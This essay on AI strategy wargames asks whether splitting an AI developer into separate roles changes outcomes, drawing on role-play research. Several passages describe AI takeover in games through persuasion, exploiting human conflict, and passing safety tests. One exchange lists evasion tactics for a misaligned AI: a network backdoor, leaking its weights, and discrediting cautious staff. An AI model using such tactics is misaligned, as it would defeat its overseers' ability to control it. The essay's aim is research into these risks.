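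However, Adler's session did include two players from one organisation, the president and the chief of staff. A president chooses the chief of staff and can dismiss them, as a chief executive can with a head of safety. The two could still differ over what to do, or one could control what the other hears. Adler doesn't report whether they disagreed or whether the chief of staff could act without the president's approval. He also doesn't explain why the White House had two seats, so the organisers may just have had one more guest than roles. Giving that seat to a company safety lead would have kept the session the same size but left the president without an adviser.

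### The power struggle in "Optimal China"

A participant in two of the group's exercises has described how much the starting assumptions affected them. The earlier exercise resembled Plan A, in which the US government is more competent and more worried about AI than the players expect it to be in reality, and leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily. China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even its economic partners, such as Brazil, were afraid to oppose the United States, so China couldn't persuade them to support its counterproposal. The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which argues for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause, as Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* explains.

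In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried party. It considered the risk of human extinction unacceptable, and American dominance in AI unacceptable too. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. This time the AIs won easily. The Chinese player had little to offer a United States that was ahead and unconcerned, and the game started about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

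During the game, a power struggle broke out at a US AI developer. It became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before anyone else uses it. This was because of the goals the AI player had drawn. The AI wanted power, within some ethical limits, but it also wanted to follow its specification, the developer's document on how its models should behave. The players used OpenAI's published specification as a reference. To the extent that the AI wanted to follow its specification, it put principles such as human rights first and obeying the system prompt second.

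Whoever wrote the prompt could therefore direct the company's AI workforce within those limits, whatever their job title. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same system prompt. They made up about 20% of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than 50% at one point. AIs with different system prompts also came into conflict with each other.

This suggests that access to the machines is a source of power, which a conventional role sheet could easily leave out. In the release case, the board member can dismiss the chief executive. But if she still has the passwords and the engineers in the data centre still answer her calls, dismissing her may not change what the AIs do. The board would need someone who could lock her out and replace the prompt, so an engineer without a board seat could matter more than a director, at least briefly. Allison counted formal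 advantages as only part of a player's power.

The participant's account omits most of the details needed to treat this as evidence about split developers. The participant doesn't identify the two sides, which could have been a CEO and a board, two executives, or the company and the US government. The participant also doesn't say whether the two sides had separate seats, whether people on one company team turned against each other, or whether the facilitator introduced the struggle as an event. The account also omits who ended up with the computers and whether the result affected the AIs' victory. If separate players fought over control, the run is an example of a split developer producing something a united team might not have. If the facilitator introduced the conflict, it shows that the facilitator thought such a conflict plausible. The session was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets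 people use what they heard but not identify who said it, so the participant withheld their own role.

The AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals, and they relied heavily on persuasion. The participant thinks that, beyond a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance will need AI advisers. Even an AI that follows its specification can become dangerous if it persuades the people who write the specification to include the AI's values. If one player represents the company, the AI has only one person to persuade. With a CEO, a safety lead and a board member, it might have to persuade all three, or it might win by setting them against each other. Splitting the developer could therefore make a takeover harder or easier, depending largely on whether the three trusted each other more than they trusted their AI advisers.

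The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. A facilitator has to decide how well persuasion works on characters nobody plays, and a player may accept a clever proposal more readily than an executive whose company is at stake.

The safety tests at the US labs did not reveal the problem either. They mainly looked for flagrantly misaligned actions, which this AI would not have taken. Having a separate player as safety lead might have made little difference here. She could have refused to sign after a bad test result, but the test found no problem. She would have needed a test for power-seeking or manipulation, and the participant believes that good tests for those don't yet exist.

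### A strike that worked briefly

The clearest report of company staff influencing events comes from Sentient Futures. The group first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged to learn the mechanics, then wrote a scenario about animal welfare and revised it before the September session in Warsaw. The AI Futures Project gave early guidance. The game ran for four rounds over three hours. Its scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for farming caged chickens.

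Animal rights advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. According to Sentient Futures, the strike worked briefly. After the second round, the exercise's organisers announced that US labs had developed artificial general intelligence. The company could now replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them.

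The employees' power depended on how hard they were to replace, so the strike could have had an effect for two rounds at most. This is plausible, but it followed from the organisers' decisions about when general intelligence arrived and whether it could do the employees' work. An employee seat would be more useful in an exercise that starts several years earlier. In a game like "Optimal China", which starts nine months before superintelligence, the employee player might have almost no needed work to withhold.

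It is also unclear who decided that the employees would strike. The advocates' players organised the strike from outside, and Sentient Futures doesn't mention anyone playing the staff. The players for the AI lab or the facilitator may have decided how many people walked out and how badly the company needed them. An employee representative might have bargained for something else, or refused to risk her colleagues' jobs for an outside campaign. Vegans are a small minority of most workforces, so a strike by them alone would normally be easy for a company to withstand. The participants were leaders of the animal movement and may have found the strike's success easier to believe than AI executives would have.

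Staff also affected the game as donors, which didn't require the company's agreement. Employees who sympathised with animals became extremely rich and gave hundreds of millions of dollars to the animal movement, partly because animal funders had built relationships with them early on. A designer who gives employees a seat therefore has to decide whether the player in that seat also controls the employees' private wealth.

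Sentient Futures warns that the quality of the results depended on how well the players took on their characters' perspectives, and that it simplified many things to keep the game moving. It presents the outcomes as a way to start thinking about strategy rather than as a prediction. No one reports a company board changing the outcome in this game or the other sessions described here.

### The written scenario and live play

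The written AI 2027 scenario is separate from the exercise, though they share a name and a starting point. Its authors decided what every faction would do. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) summarises the scenario's two endings. In one, misaligned AIs escape all human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI and a small oversight committee ends up in charge, with the CEO as just one of several members. The Project considers this concentration of power an undesirable part of the ending.

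The committee is therefore AI 2027's depiction of how a CEO might share power, not evidence that CEOs did so in live games. The scenario and the games are also not independent sources. AI 2027's own summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists wargames, trend extrapolation and expert feedback among the influences on the scenario. Later exercises were based on the scenario, so any players who set up an oversight committee in them may have got the idea from reading AI 2027.

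An exchange between a reader and one of the scenario's authors shows how the scenario differs from the exercise. In the scenario, people at the company find evidence that a system called Agent-4 is misaligned, and the committee locks the memory its copies share. The reader objected that Agent-4 would have anticipated this, since it understood the techniques for catching it and handled the company's cyber defence. The author had already considered the objection and kept the plot, replying that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at corporate politics, and that the committee might have acted out of its sight.

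The reader then suggested what Agent-4 could have done instead of waiting. It could have planted a backdoor in the company's network or let a competitor steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It could also have leaked wrongdoing by employees and committee members who favoured caution, while giving better advice to the faction that wanted to press ahead. The author answered that none of this had happened in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best so far.

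A person playing Agent-4 can act even where the scenario's author had it sit still. But play is still limited by what the players think of and by which roles are in the game. An AI player can't discredit cautious employees if the game doesn't include any, and has little reason to advise one faction against another if a single player speaks for the whole company. The cast of those early wargames isn't public, so there is no way to tell whether the tactic was missing because the players didn't think of it or because of how the game represented the company.

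The Project's later scenario about a CEO makes this more important. The Project considers it all too plausible that a CEO could use AI to become, in effect, dictator of the world, which didn't quite happen in either ending of AI 2027. The later scenario is also a written story, and an exercise with one seat for the company would struggle to reproduce it, because a CEO who controls every company decision from the first round has nobody in the company to take power from. Governments and competitors could still resist her. But if the takeover begins with secret instructions to the company's own AIs, her engineers, safety staff and perhaps her board are best placed to notice. Without seats for them, the facilitator has to decide whether anyone notices.

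### The planned online version

The organisers want to put the exercise online and eventually have millions of people play it. In their post, they proposed that large language models play the other characters, so that nobody would have to facilitate. They were looking for a software developer with an interest in game design and a deep understanding of the risks. They expected the online version to convey similar content but look and feel very different from the in-person exercise.

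At that stage it was only a plan, and the organisers were looking for staff. One commenter urged them to build it for several players from the start, with any mix of people and models, because a design that assumed one human would be hard to change later. The organisers don't appear to have announced a release, although they may have continued the work without publicity.

Using models for the other roles would remove one of the main difficulties of splitting a company, which is recruiting more players. A person could play the CEO while one model played the safety lead and another played the board chair. The quality of the opposition would then depend on the models and their instructions. If the safety lead gave way whenever the CEO sounded confident, the player might conclude that real safety leads do the same, when the cause was the model's tendency to agree with people. The designers would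 also need to keep each character's secrets separate, or the model playing the board chair might have information about the bad test before anyone had reported it.

Contrary Research has built a similar game, separate from the AI Futures Project's online version. Its *OpenBrain* role sheet is for the team that plays the leading AI company, which is named after the one in AI 2027. The game has five teams and no dice. Under the rules, each team submits its decisions privately, and an AI game master processes them together and narrates the results. People still play the main roles.

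The OpenBrain players learn from their role sheet that the company's safety team is "raising alarms you'd rather not hear", which also gives them an attitude towards the alarms. Their win condition is to stay ahead in capability, grow revenue, avoid regulation and keep their best people. Safety isn't on the list, so a team playing to win has reason to heed the alarms only if ignoring them would lead to resignations, regulation or some other loss. The AI game master decides whether that happens.

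## The Endgame and other exercises with partly represented developers

The Endgame is a megagame about the race to build advanced AI. A megagame is a wargame in which dozens of people play in many teams in one room. D. Scott Phoenix designed it to present to AI executives at a conference, and about 40 people tried it beforehand in Berkeley, California, in 2026. One of them, a game designer new to AI safety, described the session and proposed a new version in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*. According to this participant, Phoenix did not plan to run the game again after the conference.

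### Three players on every team

Teams of three played OpenAI, the US government, "Capital" (the institutional investors who fund AI), "The Public" and "The AI". Over three rounds, the teams made deals and declared actions, and the game master, or facilitator, decided what happened.

Three players are enough for a chief executive, a safety lead and a board member, but the participant mentions no roles within a company team. The participant also complains that the game treated very different organisations as uniform teams, and lists fixed roles among the things a new version would need. The OpenAI players therefore probably had no assigned roles, though they may have divided the work among themselves.

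Players also didn't have to budget money, researchers or computing power, so the OpenAI team could release a new model just by announcing it. Only the players' imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion limited them. Phoenix kept the rules simple because he had to teach them quickly, but without scarcity the people inside a company have much less to fight about. For example, a safety team that wants more computing power for testing doesn't have to take it from the product team.

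A game master can announce any event, so it is more useful to ask which events the players and rules can bring about. In The Endgame, one of the three OpenAI players could talk the other two out of a release but, as far as the participant describes the rules, could not veto it.

The Public team shows what can happen when players have no useful powers. Its players spent two rounds grumbling, then tried to launch some kind of coup against the US government, which the game left unresolved. An earlier version had a European Union team, whose players apparently found little to do. Intelligence Rising had the same problem with its additional teams. An employee representative with nothing to do in ordinary rounds might also wait and then try something drastic, and organisers could easily mistake an act of boredom for evidence of how AI company staff would behave.

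The players also disagreed about whether the AI team was a superintelligent system or people misusing powerful models. The AI 2027 exercise allows a struggle between a CEO and the company's own AI, but that is harder to play out if players aren't sure whether the AI came from a company.

### Ninety minutes against six hours

Another player had taken part in one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, which had a fairly similar format but lasted more than six hours. The Endgame lasted an hour and a half, and the player thought they had "maybe" learned about as much from it.

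This is one player's tentative impression, and they didn't say what they had learned. It also conflicts with the experience of Intelligence Rising's designers, whose attempts at a game shorter than three hours didn't work. The difference may come from the rules, since Intelligence Rising players have to learn about scores, dice and research, while The Endgame's players had almost nothing to learn before starting.

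If players do learn as much from short games, it would be easier to test whether splitting a developer matters. Four 90-minute games take six hours, so organisers could run two with single-team companies and two with split ones in the time one long exercise takes. Four games would be too few to settle much, but they would allow a comparison that nobody seems to have made.

In both exercises, the same player wanted to trust the game to respond accurately to inventive strategies but felt that the game master only had time for quick, improvised rulings. Extra company seats would make this problem worse.

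### Fixed company jobs and investors with influence

The participant's new version gives every company player a fixed job. The CEO allocates the company's resources, the chief technology officer (CTO) trains new models, and the chief operating officer (COO) handles relations with other companies. Five resources limit what anyone can do: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Each new model earns the company money but may be dangerous.

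These rules would give the three officers reasons to disagree. Suppose a company has ten units of computing power, its existing products use three, and the next model needs eight. The company is one unit short, so the CTO can train the model only if the CEO cuts back a product or the COO rents a unit from someone else. The COO could then influence the training through the terms of that deal, for instance by promising a competitor early access to the model.

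The CTO could also refuse to train a model she thought was dangerous, which is the closest this version comes to a safety veto. The participant doesn't say whether the CEO could overrule or replace her. She might have little reason to refuse for long, because the win conditions the participant considers apply to whole factions. A company would win if it met its conditions, and everyone else would lose if the AI met its own. The CEO, CTO and COO would therefore win or lose together and argue only about how to win. The participant also considers having no win conditions, but doubts that players would find that satisfying.

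In Phoenix's game, the three Capital players shared one pool of money, which the participant thinks makes little sense because investors want different things. In the new version, each investor would act alone and buy stakes in companies. A stake would pay dividends and give its owner some control over the company. One investor might sell shares in Google to buy into OpenAI, while another might care mainly about military AI.

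This could produce conflicts that a company team on its own would not. In Intelligence Rising, company teams sometimes refused to build autonomous weapons, and no shareholder could object. Here, an investor in military AI could press the CEO to accept a weapons contract even if the CTO opposed it. An investor with stakes in two competitors might push for a merger that would put one CEO out of a job.

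Investors are also the closest thing to a board in the design, but the participant doesn't say how much control a given stake gives them or whether they could jointly dismiss a CEO. Their dividends would presumably depend on the company's income, which new models increase, so most investors would have a reason to want the next model soon. A director who put safety first would need a source of power other than an investor's stake.

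The design has no seats for a safety lead or employees. No company player has the job of finding out whether a model is dangerous, and the participant suggests keeping the AI's real abilities secret. The game could therefore include a CTO who stalls a model until the CEO gives her more computing power, but not a safety lead who decides whether to report a failed test. Employees appear as "talent", a resource that a company can run out of, so they can't take actions such as publishing an open letter.

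Some outside roles could make up for part of this. The participant is tempted to divide the public among individual leaders, including labour leaders, each with power over a group of people. Another player could run the news, as in the megagame *Watch the Skies!*, and interview the others for reports. A labour leader might call a strike at an AI company and explain it to the press, but would be outside the company and have no test results to disclose or job there to lose.

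The participant is more doubtful about AI safety charities, because many of the players would probably come from that field and would in effect be playing themselves. One suggestion is to let the game masters use these charities to set benchmarks. The game masters would then supply the safety expertise, and a CEO couldn't fire them or cut their budget.

The participant invited people in or near Toronto to a possible playtest in the second or third quarter of 2026. No playtest results appear to be public, and the proposal is still a set of ideas without complete rules. The conflicts described here are therefore predictions about how people would play it.

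### Safety alarms and company scores in the Contrary simulation

Contrary Research's game gives its companies less internal structure than the redesign does, since the rules assign no jobs within a team. Teams also have little time to disagree. Each of the six rounds has a 30-second briefing, two minutes of open debate, two minutes for private deals between teams, and two minutes for each team to submit one to three actions. If the players at OpenBrain, the leading company, disagree about their safety team's alarms, they have to settle it while submitting their actions or miss part of the negotiations.

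Contrary Research's briefing for OpenBrain lists the alarms under vulnerabilities. It also warns the players that they will be responsible if Agent-3, the model they are about to finish, has real alignment problems, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The general rules add the aim of not building something the company can't control. However, none of OpenBrain's four scores measures safety, while the starting values include such a score for Prometheus, its safety-focused competitor.

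| OpenBrain's scores | Start | Prometheus's scores | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | 80 | Alignment quality | 75 |
| Revenue | 60 | Capability parity | 55 |
| Regulatory freedom | 55 | Policy influence | 65 |
| Talent retention | 65 | Funding runway | 45 |

The AI game master changes the scores after each round, and the team with the highest composite score wins. The rules don't give a formula for the composite, but suppose it is the average of the four scores. Suppose also that OpenBrain ignores the alarms and releases a model early, which adds 12 points to revenue, and that some worried researchers leave, which takes 8 points from talent retention. The composite rises by (12 − 8)/4 = 1 point, so OpenBrain gains by ignoring the safety team. If the game master had taken off 16 points for the departures, the composite would have fallen by 1 point. Each team also has a secret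 objective, which could give players another reason to heed or ignore the alarms.

If key researchers leave OpenBrain in this game, the time it needs to finish Agent-3 triples, from an expected four months to twelve. But a safety lead can't tell the government what she knows while her CEO denies it, because a single team controls everything OpenBrain discloses. The government's players learn from Contrary Research's *United States Government* that the company may be hiding safety concerns. They can question the OpenBrain team or submit an investigation as an action, but they have no one else at the company to talk to. The rules include leaking internal safety concerns to the Washington Post as a sample action, but the whole company would have to agree before OpenBrain could do this.

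Prometheus's board appears only as a threat in the briefing. According to Contrary Research's *Prometheus AI*, the board has demanded at least $5 billion in annual revenue by the middle of 2027, or the company faces restructuring. In the release case at the start of the report, the safety lead could turn to the board for help against the chief executive. Prometheus's board instead pushes a cautious company to sell more. A designer who adds a board seat to slow a company down should therefore check what the board wants. A person playing a board member might also accept a good plan in place of the revenue, but in this game only the AI game master can change the ultimatum.

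In Contrary's design, much of the argument about safety takes place between two competing companies rather than inside one. OpenBrain's disillusioned researchers see Prometheus as the ethical alternative, and Prometheus can try to recruit them. This lets their doubts affect the game without adding any seats, but it represents dissenters mainly as people who leave. The scoring doesn't account for someone who stays at OpenBrain and quietly delays the release.

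### A developer that nobody plays

In some government exercises, no participant plays the developer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organisation RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 officials, all playing Cabinet members. A facilitator may have answered for the developer when they had questions.

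The officials had to respond to criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Their own government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and turning against a national asset. In the second of two turns, a competitor appeared with an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Shamir and colleagues report that ministers had to rely on the developer's own risk assessments, which were voluntary and possibly biased. Participants wanted the government to be able to evaluate models itself, and a more structured flow of information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage. These lessons are reasonable, but they were partly built into the scenario, which gave ministers no trustworthy way to check the risks independently.

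In an exercise like this, the facilitator can decide that the developer restricts access to its model after ministers threaten its funding, but no one plays a safety researcher who disagrees with the company's reassuring assessment and calls the ministry. One extra player could have taken that role. The ministers would then have received conflicting accounts from the same company and had to decide whether to believe an employee who might be mistaken or have a grievance.

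Splitting the developer might also have given ministers a way around their political problem. When the company is a single actor, the government can only support or oppose it. If the board wanted to withdraw FlowGPT and the chief executive refused, ministers could back the board and still claim to be protecting the company they had funded. But this would have helped only in the first turn. Once the competitor had released its open-weight model, nobody at FlowGPT's developer could have stopped criminals from using that model.

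## Experiments that divided a company into roles

Researchers outside AI have come closer than any AI exercise to comparing an organisation played by one team with one split into roles. In the 1970s, J. Scott Armstrong had groups of students and managers act as the board of a drug company and varied who sat on it (*Social Irresponsibility in Management*, 1977). Economists and psychologists have also studied how a role changes what people believe about evidence everyone has read.

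### The Panalba board

The players are directors of Upjohn, an American drug company, in August 1969. Its antibiotic Panalba brings in about $18 million a year in the United States. Scientists estimate that it causes 14 to 22 deaths a year that would not happen if patients took a competitor's drug, which works as well and costs about the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) plans to ban Panalba. The directors have 45 minutes to choose one of five options: recall the drug, stop making it but sell what is left, stop advertising it, keep selling it until the ban, or keep selling it while using lawyers and political contacts to block the ban. Armstrong took the story from a real case but made up some details, including the company's accounts, to make the choice extreme.

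Armstrong gave the case to 71 managers, students and academics who were not playing the role. Of these, 97% called fighting the ban socially irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have fought it as chairman.

In the control version, the seven directors were a chairman, the president and five others with ties to the company or its shares. Three of them started out in favour of Panalba, though nothing in their role sheets stopped them from changing their minds. Armstrong then made three changes to this board:

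- In the shareholder version, the same directors also read that the board's policy was to maximise profits, and saw what each option would cost the shareholders.
- In the first stakeholder version, the policy was to consider everyone who contributes to the firm, such as employees, customers and suppliers. The accounts showed the losses to customers and employees as well.
- In the second stakeholder version, which Armstrong called the democratic board, representatives of consumers, employees, suppliers and the local community replaced four of the seven directors. They saw the fuller accounts too.

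Armstrong reported the three middle options together, as moderately irresponsible.

| Version of the board | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Told to serve shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Told to consider all groups | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Separate representatives | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

The control boards behaved almost exactly like the boards with orders to serve shareholders, without being given any such orders. The players apparently brought their own idea of what a director does. Yet when Armstrong asked 268 participants beforehand how they would act as managers, 76% chose the description that covered all the groups and 21% chose the shareholder one. Afterwards, players of every version rated their own behaviour as closer to the shareholder role than their earlier answers had been.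 In an AI exercise, a player whose role sheet gives only the title of chief executive may therefore still put profit first.

Armstrong showed some control boards the losses to customers and employees as well as to shareholders, and others only the losses to shareholders. The boards with the fuller accounts acted no more responsibly, and if anything slightly less so. The fuller accounts made a difference only when the directors also believed that customers and employees were their concern. When one team plays the whole developer, a safety report in its briefing could have just as little effect if the players don't think that acting on it is part of their job.

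### One broad instruction or four representatives

The last two rows of the table best show the effect of splitting a company into roles. Both kinds of board had a reason to care about customers and saw the fuller accounts, but one gave every director the same broad duty while the other had different people represent different groups. About the same share of boards fought the ban in each, so a single instruction prevented the worst decision about as well as four representatives did.

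The representatives may have done better at getting the drug off the market altogether. The percentages imply that 17 of the 59 democratic boards recalled Panalba, against 7 of the 57 boards with the broad instruction. Armstrong found no statistically significant difference between the two versions, and a standard test on all three outcomes gives the same result (*p* is about 0.08). A test on recalls alone gives a *p* between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the method, but choosing the most promising outcome after seeing the results overstates the evidence. The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. Armstrong would have needed about 88 groups in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 12% to 29%.

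Even a clear difference would have had two possible causes, because the four representatives replaced four insiders, two of whom had favoured the drug. The difference could have come from adding the representatives or from removing the drug's two supporters. In contrast, a designer who adds a safety lead to an AI company usually keeps the chief executive and all the other roles.

Not all the representatives had reasons to be cautious. According to the employee representative's role sheet, a ban would eliminate about 200 of Upjohn's 5,000 jobs, which would upset the people who had elected her. Suppliers had little at stake. In Armstrong's accounts, a recall cost shareholders $20 million, compared with $4 million for blocking the ban, and cost employees $2 million, compared with $0.2 million. Only the customers gained from a recall, by avoiding losses of $33.8 million. An employee representative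 at an AI developer could similarly favour a release if the staff's jobs or shares depend on it.

The democratic board also wasn't fully split into roles, because the chairman recorded one decision for the whole group, by majority vote if necessary. The consumer representative could argue and vote, but she could not take the evidence to the FDA or block the decision on her own. In the terms used for AI exercises, she was a person with a title inside a shared team. The Panalba study is therefore evidence about how the choice of participants affects a joint decision, but not about what would happen if the safety lead could go to the board or the employee representative could publish a letter.

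### Why two people read the same evidence differently

Once players hold separate jobs, they may disagree even when they have the same information. Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961), in *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*, tested a possible reason for the role-dependent forecasts that Avin and colleagues cite. They hypothesized that people who estimate costs or sales expect an error in one direction to hurt them more than an error in the other, and adjust their estimates to avoid the worse error. In the second experiment, they set the rewards explicitly and compared asymmetric rewards with symmetric ones.

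A calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided rewards can lead people who agree on the facts to opposite decisions. Suppose the safety lead and the chief executive in the release case agree that the model has a 20% chance of causing serious harm. If a harmful release would hurt someone *k* times as much as holding back a harmless model, that person should oppose the release when the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + *k*). The safety lead would take the blame for a missed danger, so her *k* is 9 and her threshold is 10%. The chief executive also has investors to answer to, so her *k* is 2 and her threshold is 33%. The safety lead therefore opposes the release, and the chief executive orders it.

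Roles also change what people think the facts are. The best-known experiments use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony and predict the award made by a judge who also read them. They then have half an hour to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they fail, the judge's award takes effect.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when players learned which side they were on. Some knew from the start. David Autor explains in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) that the others learned their side just before negotiating, after they had read the case and made their predictions. Players who knew their side from the start settled less often. Autor points out that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis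 accounted for differences in the players' beliefs, which suggests that knowing their side biased players as they read the case. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found largely the same results.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a follow-up with 49 pairs of business students. In the ordinary version, the motorcyclist's prediction of the award was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's, and 35% of pairs (nine of 26) failed to settle. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions differed by $4,676 on average, which could easily have been chance, and only 4% (one of 23) failed to settle. In earlier work, warning people about the bias had not helped, because they expected it in their opponent but thought they were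 immune.

Players seem to believe the positions they argue. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants were assigned roles in a court case. After hearing that the judge had already decided the case, they gave their own verdicts, which still leaned towards their assigned side. In the experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, people who had taken a side kept their slanted view in private and when they had an incentive to be objective. So a player who says in the debrief that she thought the model was too dangerous is probably sincere, but she might have held the opposite view just as sincerely if she had been assigned the role of chief executive.

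### Realistic disagreement and disagreement from the role sheet

This bias can spoil split play, but it can also make it more realistic, because real organisations have the same bias. Holger Spamann (2024) cites evidence that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards the side they represent, and Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff mention similar signs among people who negotiate teachers' contracts. Safety staff at an AI company may likewise find a failed test more alarming than the chief executive does. A game that treats the developer as a single team is likely to leave out that difference, because the players all read the evidence from the same position.

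A game can create disagreement between roles in half an hour by assigning them at random, whatever the players knew or thought beforehand. The strength of the disagreement depends on how the designer describes the roles, and the designer rarely has a measurement from a real company to match. Spamann also cites a warning from Eigen and Listokin that real lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so their jobs may not have caused their opinions. The same is true of someone who joins a safety team because she already thinks AI is dangerous. A player assigned that role at random lacks the years of conviction that led the real person to it, and she may give way sooner or overact to compensate.

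Role sheets can also affect how players see one another. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which people played detectives questioning suspects about a mock theft. Some were told beforehand that 80% of suspects were guilty, and others that 20% were. This substantially affected whether they thought their suspect was guilty after the interview. People who only listened to recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30% when the detective had expected innocence, though the difference was just short of the usual standard of significance. A chief executive whose briefing describes the safety team as nervous may question the safety lead in a way that makes the lead sound nervous to both the chief executive and a listening board member.

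Designers can estimate how much of a disagreement comes from how players read the evidence. They could give everyone the same test report and collect private estimates of the risk before handing out the roles. A second estimate after ten minutes of preparation would show how much each player's view had changed. They could also have every player list the weaknesses of her own position before the meeting, as the business students did. If the chief executive and the safety lead then agree, their disagreement was probably about the evidence, but if they still disagree, conflicting goals or rewards are a more likely cause.

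The lawsuit experiments also show that a delay can come from deadlock rather than caution. When a safety lead and a chief executive can't agree before the turn ends, the company holds the model back if the rules require both signatures, and releases it if the chief executive's order stands by default. In the lawsuit experiments, a judge decided the case when talks failed, and in the Panalba experiments, the board could vote. In an AI exercise, the designer's rule for deadlock could decide many games without either player persuading the other.

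### Role-play as a forecast

All this would matter less if role-play reliably predicted what real organisations do. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong that favours role-play over imagining oneself in another person's position. Armstrong had already collected some evidence in the Panalba paper, including a study by Crow and Noel. Participants played the leader of Mexico in a disguised version of the events that led to the US annexation of Texas, and chose a response from 1 (peaceful) to 11 (warlike). Historians thought the best response would have been 1 or 2, which 1% of the players chose. The real leader's disastrous choice was about a 4 or 5, which 57% chose.

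The Panalba boards' decisions also matched history. The real Upjohn got a judge to block the FDA and used political pressure, and 79% of the control boards chose the same option. None of the players had heard of Panalba, so they weren't copying the answer from memory. However, the president's role sheet described both methods as suggestions from a company lawyer and a lobbyist, and named a judge who would be willing to help, so the boards could choose this option without having to think of it themselves.

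Such matches are easy to overrate, because all fifty-seven boards faced the same decision and so make up only one test of the method. Someone guessing among the five options would have picked Upjohn's decision one time in five. A forecasting method has to succeed across many conflicts, and researchers have to choose them without favouring those that suit role-play. Armstrong chose Panalba because it was extreme, which was sensible for studying irresponsibility but makes the case a poor sample of what boards decide. The comparisons with Green and Graefe also raise the questions of how the researchers chose the conflicts and whether independent teams get similar accuracy with others. Independent replication is more valuable because Armstrong took part in both lines of work.

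Armstrong reviewed 13 studies that compared role-play with ordinary experiments and found substantial differences in only two. That is encouraging, but in one pair of studies, people who pretended they were about to get an electric shock gave questionnaire answers similar to those of people who expected a real one, while their bodies reacted differently. Similarly, a player who overrules the safety lead in a game doesn't feel what an executive might feel before releasing a system that could kill people.

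These comparisons set acting a role against judging from outside, or against a laboratory experiment. They don't test whether more seats make a forecast better. Intelligence Rising's company teams and the four-seat company in the release case are both role-plays, so the evidence for role-play doesn't favor either. AI exercises are also harder to assess because nobody can yet check them against the events they simulate. They could try to reproduce a past decision instead, but most people interested in AI already know how OpenAI's 2023 board dispute ended.

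### A randomised test for AI exercises

An AI exercise could borrow Armstrong's method and randomly assign each group to play the release decision with the developer either as a single team or split into roles. Organizers would then record whether the company delays releasing a finished system for at least a turn over safety concerns when a competitor is close behind. No team did so in the 43 documented games of Intelligence Rising.

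Both versions should use four players, so that the split version doesn't do better just because more people looked at the problem. In the single-team version, all four would read everything and hand in one decision. In the split version, the same material would be divided among them by role, and each could act separately. The organisers would have to decide in advance how safe the AI system really is, have every facilitator run both versions, and publish the deadlock rule before the first game. They would also have to continue play after the decision, so that waiting could prove to be the better choice. A third version, with job titles but one shared decision, would show whether separate powers have any effect beyond that of arguing from different roles.

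The number of games depends on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. Suppose that 5% of single-team developers would delay (*p*₁) and 30% of split ones would (*p*₂), with an average of 17.5% (*p̄*). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, the usual formula for the number of games in each version is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

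The two terms in the square brackets come to 1.05 and 0.43, and the result is 35.1, which rounds up to 36 games per version, or 72 in all. The organisers would expect about 2 delays in the single-team games and 11 in the split ones. With counts this small, a more cautious calculation gives about 43 games per version, and detecting a smaller effect would take far more.

| Single-team developers that delay | Split developers that delay | Games per version | Games in all |
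|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| 5% | 30% | 36 | 72 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 | 282 |

Seventy-two games is about as many as the published record of Intelligence Rising, which consists of 43 games played over almost four years and about 30 earlier free-form events. At the average length of the 43 games, 72 would take roughly 330 hours to play.

If the organisers ran only the split version and compared it with the existing games, they could not tell whether splitting the developer caused any difference. If 3 of 20 split developers delayed, the difference from 0 of 43 would be statistically significant (*p* is about 0.03). But the new games would also have different players, probably different facilitators, and an ending designed to make waiting possible, and any of these could produce three delays.

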